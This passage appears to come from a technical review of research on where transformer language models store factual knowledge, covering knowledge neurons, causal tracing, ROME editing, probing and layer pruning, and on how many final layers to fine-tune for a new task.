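Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the method of Dai and colleagues to grammar instead of facts. They searched BERT for the neurons behind a grammatical choice, such as "this" or "these" before a noun. The method found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "these" and "several" less likely.

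The grammar neurons were in the same topmost layers as the fact neurons, and the method selected a similarly small number of each. But zeroing the grammar neurons overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's grammatical choices. Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests on other models, in which editing fact neurons succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases.

The plural neuron also affected the word "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but appears more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together. They conclude that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns", which they do not consider knowledge.

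BERT could keep both grammar and facts in its topmost layers, so the shared location does not prove that facts are stored elsewhere. But it does mean that finding a neuron there is not evidence that the neuron holds a fact. The paper's appendix also shows that integrated gradients does not automatically favour layers near the output, which counts against a simple version of the criticism. When Niu and colleagues searched GPT-2 for neurons behind singular nouns, 11 of the 14 they found in one test were in the first layer.

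Dai and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply. They anticipated part of the objection in their original paper, where they compared several wordings of each fact to filter out neurons that carry grammatical information. They also presented their edits as a proof of concept. Others still accept the broader idea that feed-forward blocks store facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the probing and editing studies as strong evidence for it, but that claim does not specify which layers store the facts.

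Balogh's more specific criticism concerns the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small, where Balogh had identified 27 neurons that regulate predictions in general, for instance by pushing the model towards common words or suppressing unlikely candidates. Balogh applied the attribution method of Dai and colleagues to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of them belonged to the group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of these neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 prompts, although the prompts had answers as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter".

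Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points, the opposite of what happened in BERT. Balogh argues that integrated gradients shows which neurons influence the answer, not which ones store the fact, and compares the neurons to highway signs, which direct traffic but don't contain the destinations.

A second test measured factual recall from the last block's contribution alone. Across 160 factual prompts, the right answer ranked in the top ten only 11% of the time. For the prompt about France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. The block's output succeeded when the wording left little choice, as in "300,000 km per", where the answer is "second".

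These results apply only to one layer of one small model. Balogh found no comparable group of neurons in any other layer, so the experiments don't show what happens in layers 7 to 9, where the answer usually emerges. The results also fit BERT poorly, because Dai and colleagues found almost no overlap between the knowledge neurons for facts with different relations. If those neurons were general controls, such facts would share many of them. Balogh leaves the question open for BERT. The finding matters most to someone who plans to train only the last layer or two, because those weights may not store a fact but only control whether the model outputs it.

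### Encoders and decoders

BERT is an encoder-only model, so evidence from it may not carry over to decoder-only models such as GPT-2 and Llama. A study of editing found a difference between the two types.

In *Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models*, Beniwal, Nandagopan D and Singh (2024) fine-tuned several models to judge whether a statement was true. They then reversed a model's verdict on one statement at a time and checked whether the new verdict carried over to paraphrases in six languages. Their editing method changed only four layers at once. The table gives the average success rates for multilingual BERT (an encoder) and a small version of BLOOM (a decoder), both fine-tuned on English.

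| Layers edited | Multilingual BERT (12 layers) | BLOOM (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 70.2% | 61.2% |
| Middle four | 77.9% | 70.0% |
| Last four | 78.7% | 59.2% |

Beniwal and colleagues conclude that encoders store facts mainly in their last layers and decoders in their middle layers. The result for BLOOM, a decoder, is fairly clear, since editing the last four layers worked even less well than editing the first four. The result for BERT, an encoder, is less clear, since the last four layers beat the middle four by less than one percentage point. However, BLOOM's "middle" layers were layers 14 to 17 of 24, which are in the upper half and would count as deep by Yu and Ananiadou's standard.

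The study measured where an edit works best, which may not be where the original fact is stored. After Beniwal and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOM on Hindi, Hindi edits worked better in the first four layers (92.4%) than in the middle four (85.6%). They take this to mean that the fine-tuning stored the information in the first layers. But fine-tuning seems more likely to have changed which layers were easiest to edit than to have moved the model's existing facts. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to apply the BERT results directly to decoders. If a decoder stores facts in its upper-middle layers, training only the last few layers would leave most of those facts in frozen layers.

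### Attribution studies from 2025 and 2026

Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, compared three attribution methods on MiniGPT-4, which describes images using Llama-2 7B as its language component. Their own method identifies neurons whose activity changes when an object, such as a bear, disappears from the picture, and these neurons were mainly in the middle and later layers. A gradient-based method favoured the earlier layers, and a method based on activations and feed-forward weights favoured the final layer.

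They then added noise to each set of neurons and checked whether the object vanished from the model's description. The neurons from the final layer had the weakest effect on the target object, which suggests that those neurons had little to do with that object in particular. This matters for text models because *Precise Localization of Memories* adapted its scoring from the third method. But recognising a bear in a picture is different from recalling a capital city, so the comparison is better evidence about the methods than about where facts are stored.

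*ACE* (2025), a paper on editing facts that take several steps to recall, measured how much each layer of Qwen3-8B raised the log probability of an answer. In the example it plots, the most active layers were deep, as in Yu and Ananiadou's study. But *ACE* concludes that these layers appear mainly to generate the output, and that knowledge begins to accumulate in shallower attention layers.

A signal in the deeper layers can also reflect a model's judgement about whether it knows a fact, rather than the fact itself. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) asked Qwen2.5 models whether they knew the answer to a question. In models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the signal for this yes-or-no judgement was strongest about two thirds of the way up. Earlier work on other models used causal tracing, which restores parts of a disrupted model to see which ones bring back the answer,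 and placed the facts themselves about a third of the way up. Someone who measured only how well a model reports what it knows could therefore mistake the layers that make the judgement for the layers that hold the facts.

One way to answer the objection from grammar is to look for layers that matter more for facts than for other words. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) switches off several neighbouring feed-forward blocks at a time to find the group that contributes selectively to factual tokens. It also reports that feed-forward blocks separate factual words from function words, such as "the" and "of", better than attention does. Switching off blocks is a fairer test than ranking neurons by their total effect, but it still measures an effect on the output. It would also work less well if several parts of the model could supply the same fact, because the other parts might compensate for the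 blocks that were switched off. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) argues that retrieval is redundant in this way.

The apparent location of facts changes most when researchers start from the subject of a fact instead of the answer. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports neurons, mainly in layers 0 to 5, that respond consistently to the same person or place across many prompts, even when the name is misspelled or in another language. Intervening on these neurons affected whether the model could access facts about the subject. The effect was clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the six other models. These neurons might only identify the subject, while later layers supply the facts. Still, a method that scores neurons only at the position of the answer would be unlikely to find them.

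## Weighing the evidence that facts are stored in lower and middle layers

Most of the evidence that facts are stored in the lower and middle layers comes from experiments in which researchers interfere with the model's computation at a name such as "Space Needle" and check whether it can still produce "Seattle" several words later.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing, which runs the same prompt through the model three times:

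1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the program saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model loses track of what the subject is, so the probability of the right answer falls.
3. In the restoration run, the program adds noise again but puts back one saved state, at one token position and one layer. The model computes everything after that as usual.

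If putting back a state recovers the answer, that state must carry information that the noise destroyed. For a correct answer $o$ and the hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, the indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{corrupted, clean } h_i^{\ell}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing to a prompt about the Space Needle. The probability of "Seattle" was 92.3% in the clean run and 0.1% in the corrupted run. If restoring one state raised that probability to 40.1%, the state's indirect effect would be 40 percentage points.

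Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, Meng and colleagues found that noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from there.

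They then restored the outputs of only the feed-forward blocks or only the attention. At the subject's last token, the feed-forward effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. In a further test, they restored a clean state but held the later feed-forward blocks at that position to their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states higher up kept most of theirs. The model therefore seems to need the feed-forward blocks in between to get from the subject's name to facts about it.

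Layer 15 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers is less than a third of the way up, which is lower than "middle" suggests. Training only the last quarter of the model would freeze the whole region around it. The exact layer is uncertain, however, because Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at once when they traced the separate components. Hase and colleagues found that with smaller groups, the peaks for individual facts moved towards the first and last layers.

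*Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) repeated the tracing on a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, and again found strong feed-forward effects in the middle layers at the subject's last token, along with strong attention effects in roughly layers 1 to 5. The location can depend on how a prompt presents the knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The effect peaked in earlier layers when the prompt gave a rule as a formula or a description, and in middle layers when it gave a specific instance.

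Tracing can't show which weights supplied a piece of information, because it restores activations rather than weights. The state after layer 15 contains everything the first 15 layers have added, so a strong effect there shows only that the information has arrived by that layer.

### Writing a fact into one layer

To test the weights directly, Meng and colleagues tried to change a fact by altering a single matrix. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the second matrix $W$ of one feed-forward block. It treats this matrix as a memory that turns a key vector, representing the subject, into a value vector, representing what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

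1. It runs texts that end in "Space Needle" through the model and records the expanded vector inside the block at the last token. The average over 50 texts with random openings is the key $k_*$.
2. It searches for a block output $v_*$ that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
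3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as intended. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k$. The matrix $C$ captures which directions are common among keys from Wikipedia text, and its inverse gives those directions less weight. The outputs for keys of unrelated subjects therefore change little.

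Meng and colleagues tested ROME and ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, on the original prompt and on paraphrases, and how often it still gave the true answer a higher probability for similar subjects.

| Method | New answer, original prompt | New answer, paraphrases | True answer, similar subjects |
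|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but damaged its recall of neighbouring facts. Limiting the weight changes protected the neighbouring facts, but the model often failed to recall the new fact when the prompt was paraphrased. ROME mostly avoided both problems.

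Meng and colleagues also varied where ROME made its edit. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, close to the peak from tracing. The researchers took this match as confirmation that the middle feed-forward blocks store facts, and they conjectured that any one of these blocks could hold any fact.

Even a successful edit changes a fact in only one direction. After ROME changes a model's answer about where the Space Needle is, a prompt about the iconic landmark in Seattle can still produce "the Space Needle". Meng and colleagues conclude that the model stores the two directions separately.

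### Recall in three steps

Geva and colleagues studied how information travels from the subject to the answer. They used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion weights, and about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. They divide recall into three steps:

1. Lower feed-forward blocks enrich the subject, adding many related facts to the residual stream at its last token.
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the final position.
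3. Attention in later layers uses the relation to extract the right answer from the subject's position.

To find the layers where information reaches the final position, they blocked that position from attending to certain tokens in a few neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J). Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens in earlier layers cut it by 35–45%. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the subject.

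For the enrichment step, they applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They counted how many of these appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive feed-forward blocks in the early layers cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

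These counts measure only whether the model has gathered related words. To study the extraction step, where the model finds the particular answer, Geva and colleagues looked at what each layer added at the final position. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL prompts, the output of at least one attention layer had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward blocks. When attention extracted an answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so attention did more than copy the top-ranked word from there.

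Some factual information may be in the attention weights. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights linked the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, most of these heads were in layers 24 to 45. This complicates the case for the lower layers, because training the last quarter of the model would change some of these heads. The percentages are rough because the method approximates each head by applying it to plain token embeddings.

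More recent models seem to finish enriching the subject even earlier. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* tested this by taking the hidden states at the subject's tokens after a given layer and using them unchanged in every layer above. Across 2,000 facts per model, the lowest layer at which the model still gave the right answer was on average around layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

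This result shows only that the subject's own position needs no further processing after layer 5. The other positions are still processed through all the layers, so the model may not have found "Seattle" by then. Later attention or feed-forward blocks could supply it from a good description of the subject.

The researchers also searched for other sets of layers that could serve the same function at the subject's position. They found one for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These backup sets finished much later, around layers 14 and 18 on average. It is unclear whether the models ever use them in normal operation, but they suggest that a fact can depend on several layers and that freezing or training any single layer would not control it.

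### Reading facts from the middle layers

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, looked for facts in the hidden states of Llama models. They used prompts about 50 chemical elements, such as "The atomic number of Mg is", in 11 wordings. For each layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict the correct value from the hidden state at the last token. The probes already worked well in the middle layers.

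When Lei and Cooper applied the logit lens to Llama-3-8B, the probability of the answer token rose only in the later layers. They conclude that the middle layers encode factual knowledge and the later layers turn it into language.

Results from differently worded prompts supported this account. After a question such as "What is the group of Mg?", the model's next word is usually "The" rather than the answer. In the later layers, the probes predicted the element's group (its column in the periodic table) much less accurately after questions than after sentences that led directly to the answer. The later layers also held less information about facts that the prompt was not about. With prompts about atomic number, a probe could predict an element's group from the early and middle layers, but much less accurately near the output.

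A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Lei and Cooper also altered the model's hidden states. In layer 20 of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B, they replaced an element's hidden state with one calculated from its place in the periodic table and the states for other elements. With the best arrangements, more than 70% of the model's answers were within 2 of the correct atomic number. The model therefore uses this information, at least for the periodic table, which is unusually regular and appears often in training data.

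Probing, like tracing, examines activations rather than weights, so a value that a probe can read at layer 40 may have come from weights in any layer below it. But the study helps explain why methods that start from the answer point to the deeper layers, because that is where the answer first becomes readable as a word.

### Removing the deeper layers

If the deeper layers store facts, deleting them should make a model forget. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* reports this test on seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. For each number of layers to delete, the researchers chose the block of consecutive layers whose input and output were most similar. This was usually a deep block, though it excluded the final layer. They then did a small amount of fine-tuning on ordinary web text to repair the mismatch between the layers on either side of the deleted block.

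As layers were removed, scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU barely changed at first, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after about 45–55% of the layers were gone in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell as soon as any layers were removed. The researchers suggest that the lower layers are critical for storing knowledge and the deeper ones for reasoning.

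For Llama-2, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that the deepest quarter of its layers holds the only copy of the facts in MMLU. But MMLU shows the model four options, and recognising an answer is easier than producing it. The researchers also had Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning first, and scores again held up, although the options were still in the prompt.

The scoring method can change which layers seem to matter. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in different ways. Only the earliest layers seemed important when they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, but removing middle and deeper layers also caused large drops in score when the models had to generate their answers.

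Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge is concentrated in the shallow layers. This inference is weak because removing an early layer can disrupt almost any task. Also, in one of their main retrieval tests, the model had to find a matching pair in the prompt, which requires no stored facts.

A model may still store an answer that it fails to produce. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half of the individual weights from Qwen3-8B, rather than whole layers. They tested the pruned model on questions that the original could answer both freely and from a list of choices. For 12% of these questions in English and 50% in Bengali, the pruned model could still pick the right answer from the list but could no longer produce it freely. In those cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions. Multiple-choice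 scores can therefore overstate how well a pruned model works, and testing only its free answers can miss knowledge it has retained.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that multiple-choice scores survive better than longer generated answers:

- Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and fine-tuned it on the original model's own answers. It kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4% on generated answers.
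- *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) found that removing even a few layers can ruin long chains of reasoning while scores on knowledge tasks remain stable.

In Shrestha and colleagues' tests, the model generated maths solutions, code and summaries, so its poor results on these tasks do not show that it lost facts.

Removing layers does more damage to small models. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) compares ways of removing 7 of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B and repairing the rest. With three of these methods, accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 70.0% to between 41.6% and 47.1%. The methods chose which layers to remove rather than simply taking the deepest, so the results don't show where the model stores facts, but they are a reason not to assume that every model can do without a quarter of its layers.

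Removing weights throughout a model also seems to damage recall sooner than removing deep layers. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) found that models became significantly worse at recalling facts once pruning removed more than 30% of their weights, but could still largely use information in the prompt after losing 60–70%. The contrast with Llama-2 on MMLU would make sense if most facts were in the lower layers, but the models and tests differ too much for the comparison to show this.

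Pruning results moderately support the view that the deepest layers are not essential for factual knowledge. They cannot show that these layers store no facts, since another layer may hold the same information.

### Whether location tells us where to train

Tracing and editing seem consistent with each other, because tracing finds the layer that holds a fact and ROME changes the fact in that layer. Meng and colleagues compared the two using averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked whether the two also matched for individual facts.

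They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and measured the tracing effect at each layer. Many facts peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that popular editing methods change in this model. They then tried to replace each fact with a false one at nine different layers and calculated a rewrite score:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

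A score of 1 means the edit raised the false answer's probability to 100%. If facts are easiest to change where tracing finds them, high tracing effects should go with high rewrite scores. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores the choice of layer explained by itself, and how much more was explained when they added the tracing effect. For ROME, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

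Inserting a false fact may have been the wrong test, so they tried four others: making the model give the answer it gave in the corrupted run, erasing a fact, strengthening a fact, and making the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject. The last task, which they called Fact Forcing, has little practical use but closely resembles causal tracing. The table shows the share of variation explained for ROME and for fine-tuning five neighbouring layers with a limit on weight changes.

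| Task | ROME: layer alone | ROME: layer and tracing | Fine-tuning: layer alone | Fine-tuning: layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact | 94.7% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Restore the corrupted run's answer | 29.4% | 31.0% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Erase a fact | 85.7% | 85.8% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Strengthen a fact | 88.0% | 88.0% | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Fact Forcing | 42.2% | 42.5% | 63.4% | 66.6% |

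The largest gain was 3.2 percentage points, for fine-tuning on Fact Forcing. Two further methods, fine-tuning a single layer and MEMIT (which spreads a ROME-style edit over several layers), produced no larger gain. Even for Fact Forcing, Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

ROME's rewrite scores may have left little variation for tracing to explain. They averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the 94.7% may reflect ROME's failure at the last layer. ROME probably fails there because it writes its change at the subject's position, and no later attention layer remains to carry the change to the answer. For paraphrases, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in ROME's results for false facts. That left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added just 2.4 points.

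The finding also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a different way of measuring location. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, the facts for which knowing the location should have helped most. All the tests used short English prompts and models with at most 6 billion weights.

Hase and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that tracing shows where hidden states carry a fact, while editing shows where a change can best alter the output. The second is that an edit in one layer can override information that several other layers add to the residual stream. They present this as a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

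This resembles Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers, but Hase and colleagues find it surprising, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones. Both papers cite a 2021 study of BERT by Zhao and colleagues, but Meng and colleagues take it as evidence that layers can be reordered with little effect, while Hase and colleagues take it as evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

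*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, a later paper, offers an explanation for why an edit can succeed even where the fact isn't stored. If recall takes several necessary steps, changing any one of them can be enough.

Wang and Veitch (2025) go further in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* and question whether a successful edit is evidence of location at all. They tried to make a 7-billion-weight model answer truthfully by changing the output of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Heads selected with a probe worked far better than random ones when the edit was simple, but when it was optimised, random heads were often just as good, and both sets worked about as well as training across the whole model. Editing a single head was also as effective for 5 of 24 randomly chosen heads.

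Truthfulness is a general habit, so it may be easier than a single fact to change from many places in the model. Still, the experiment shows a weakness in using ROME to confirm the results of tracing. If ROME's edits work better in the middle layers, that may be because the method suits those layers rather than because the facts are stored there.

These results weaken the case for choosing which layers to train by where facts seem to be stored, whether that is the middle layers or the deeper ones. The choice of layer still explained much of the variation in most of these tests, so trying different layers is more informative than tracing facts and training the layers where they appear.

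The best layer to edit also depends on the goal. Hase and colleagues measured how much each edit disturbed the model's other knowledge of the same subject, and edits to later layers generally disturbed it less. Including this measure in the overall score reduced the advantage of the earlier layers and moved the best results slightly towards the middle layers.

### What each method measures

Much of the disagreement about where facts are located comes from conflating storage, retrieval and expression. Storage refers to the weights that hold a fact. Retrieval brings the fact into the residual stream and moves it to the final position. Expression makes the answer the most likely next word.

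| Method | What it intervenes on | Layers it points to | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (Dai and colleagues) | Single feed-forward neurons at the blank | Topmost layers of BERT | Mainly expression |
| Log-probability scores (Yu and Ananiadou) | Nothing at first, then switches off the top-scoring neurons | Upper half of Llama-7B | Expression and late retrieval |
| Logit lens | Nothing; reads hidden states through the output matrix | Upper layers | Expression |
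| Causal tracing (Meng and colleagues) | Hidden states, after noise on the subject | About a third of the way up GPT-2 XL | Retrieval |
| ROME at different layers (Meng and colleagues) | One feed-forward matrix | Middle layers, though many others work | Where one can write a fact; weak evidence of storage |
| Blocking attention (Geva and colleagues) | Links from the final position to the subject | Middle to upper layers | Retrieval: moving the answer |
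| Switching off feed-forward blocks (Geva and colleagues) | Ten neighbouring blocks at the subject | Lower layers | Retrieval; indirect evidence of storage |
| Holding the subject's state fixed (*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*) | All later states at the subject | Around layer 5 of 32 or 8 of 36 | Retrieval: enriching the subject |
| Linear probes (Lei and Cooper) | Nothing; reads hidden states | Middle layers | The result of retrieval, before expression |
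| Layer pruning (*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*) | Whole layers | Lower and middle layers for multiple choice | All three together |

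## Choosing how many final layers to train for a new task

A model learning only a new task or answer format does not need to store new facts, so the number of layers to train depends mainly on the task. The usual advice to train the last quarter of the layers comes from a 2019 study of BERT and RoBERTa, and tests on newer decoder-only models only partly support it.

### Where the quarter rule comes from

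In *What Would Elsa Do?*, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned 12-layer base and 24-layer large versions of both models on GLUE, a collection of language tasks in English. In every run they trained the output part, which turns the final hidden state into a label. They first froze the embeddings and the lower half of the layers, then froze one more layer at a time until only the output part was left to train. They averaged each result over five runs.

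The table gives some of BERT-base's scores. They are accuracies, except for MRPC (an F1 score) and for STS-B and CoLA (correlations multiplied by 100).

| Task | All 12 layers trained | Last 3 trained | Output part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 84.2 | 82.0 | 56.4 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.7 | 90.8 | 84.9 |
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 88.8 | 88.0 | 78.1 |
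| MRPC (paraphrases) | 90.3 | 85.4 | 81.5 |
| RTE (like MNLI, with little data) | 67.6 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 58.3 | 47.5 | 29.4 |

Training the last three layers kept at least 90% of the full fine-tuning score on every task except CoLA, where it kept 81%. Lee and colleagues excluded CoLA as an outlier when they calculated how many layers each model needs to reach 90%. Without CoLA, BERT-large needed 6 of its 24 layers and RoBERTa-large needed 7, but RoBERTa-base needed 5 of 12, or 42%. The figure of "a quarter" is therefore approximate and fits only three of the four models.

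Training only the output part gave 64% of the full quality on average. Scores rose quickly as the first few layers were added to training, and every model was close to its full score once half its layers were being trained. On SST-2, the large models did slightly better with 12 to 16 layers frozen than with none.

The 90% threshold is more lenient than it sounds, because a model can score well on some of these tasks without learning anything. Both RoBERTa models scored 81.2 on MRPC with all their layers frozen, the score a model gets by labeling every pair a paraphrase. Relative to that baseline, training the last three layers of BERT-base gave less than half the improvement of full training (4.2 points out of 9.1). On RTE, where guessing gives about 50%, training those layers gave about 70% of the improvement.

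Lee and colleagues may have underestimated how well models with frozen layers can perform. They chose the best learning rate for full training on each task and reused it for the frozen runs, which might have done better with a different one.

GLUE doesn't test recall, which is a bigger limitation for factual work. In MNLI, for example, the model sees both sentences and only has to compare them. A good score with nine frozen layers therefore shows that the last three can learn to use what the lower layers extract from the input, but not that they can learn to retrieve "Seattle" in response to a new kind of question. Later papers often omit these qualifications. *A Multi-Encoder Frozen-Decoder Approach for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) cites the study as showing that 25% of the layers retain 90% of performance, without mentioning CoLA.

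### Tests on decoder-only models

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on decoder-only models in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They divided the layers of OLMo2 models into five equal groups and applied LoRA to one or more groups at a time, keeping the number of trained weights roughly constant. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

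| Model | LoRA on all layers | Best choice of groups (1 is nearest the input) | A poor choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 19% | – | 13.5% (group 5) |
| OLMo2-7B | 28% | 37.5% (group 2) | – |
| OLMo2-13B | 27% | 30% (groups 2–4) | 22% (group 1) |
| OLMo2-32B | 29% | 32% (groups 2–3) | 25% (group 1) |

For the 1B model, training only the final fifth was clearly worse than training every layer. The best results for the larger models came from groups that included the second fifth, which a run that trains only the last quarter, or even the last half, would freeze. (Zhao and colleagues call the winning group in the 7B model "upper-middle", but their notation counts from the input.)

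In the 13B model, the final layers were a poor choice mainly when very few of them were trained. When Zhao and colleagues divided the layers into ten groups, training the last group gave 38.2% on ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language. This was the worst result of the ten, while the fifth group gave 47.7%. With three groups, the last third gave 45.5%, compared with 47.2% for the middle third.

Other studies also favour training the middle layers. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) divided Llama-3-8B-Instruct into four regions and trained each separately on logic problems. On ProofWriter, a test of deduction from stated rules, training the better middle region gave a score of 57.7%, compared with 46.4% for the last region and 37.3% for the first. In two other tests, the better middle region led the last by 8 points on LogicalDeduction and by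 less than 3 points on FOLIO, where each score had a margin of error of over 2 points.

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, tested a model that answers questions about images and uses the 28-layer Qwen2-7B for language. Training only the last five layers of Qwen2-7B taught the model little, while training the first 23 worked about as well as training all 28.

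Other evidence favours training the deeper layers. In *L2-LoRA*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) applied LoRA to one layer of Llama2-7B at a time and trained it on maths problems. Training deeper layers improved the model's maths more than training lower layers did, but the gains were only around one or two percentage points. Zhao and colleagues also tested maths, so the type of task can't explain the disagreement. It may come from differences between the models, or from training single layers instead of groups.

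Two unusual training methods did best with lower layers:

- *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) trained each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B separately with MeZO, which estimates how to change the weights from forward passes alone. Layer 6 was best on two of three tasks and tied with six other layers on the third. The paper also reports that the choice of layer matters much less with ordinary gradients.
- *S0 Tuning* (2026) trained the starting states of the recurrent layers in Qwen3.5-4B, leaving the weights alone. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the first eight of these layers gained 23.8 percentage points, the middle eight 19.0 and the last eight 13.1. This was a single run per setting.

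Neither result says much about ordinary fine-tuning, but both show that the final layers have no general advantage in learning a task.

For a decoder-only model, the last half is a safer first choice than the last quarter. By the formulas for the layers alone, training the last half takes 67% of the compute of full training, compared with 50% for the last quarter. With LoRA, the figures are 50% and 42%. If the task involves reasoning, LoRA on the middle layers is also worth trying, though it saves little compute. The groups of layers that did best in Zhao and colleagues' tests start a fifth of the way up, so backpropagation must pass through 80% of the layers. Training them with LoRA takes about 60% of the compute of full training, compared with 67% for LoRA on every layer.

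None of these tests isolates a change of format, such as answering factual questions in one word. Training only the final layers may be enough for that if the model brings the answer to the final position equally well with the old and new prompts. If the new wording disrupts retrieval, lower layers may need training too. In GPT-2 XL, for example, training only the last quarter of the layers would freeze about half of those where Geva and colleagues found most of the attention heads that link subjects to answers.

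### When the input has changed

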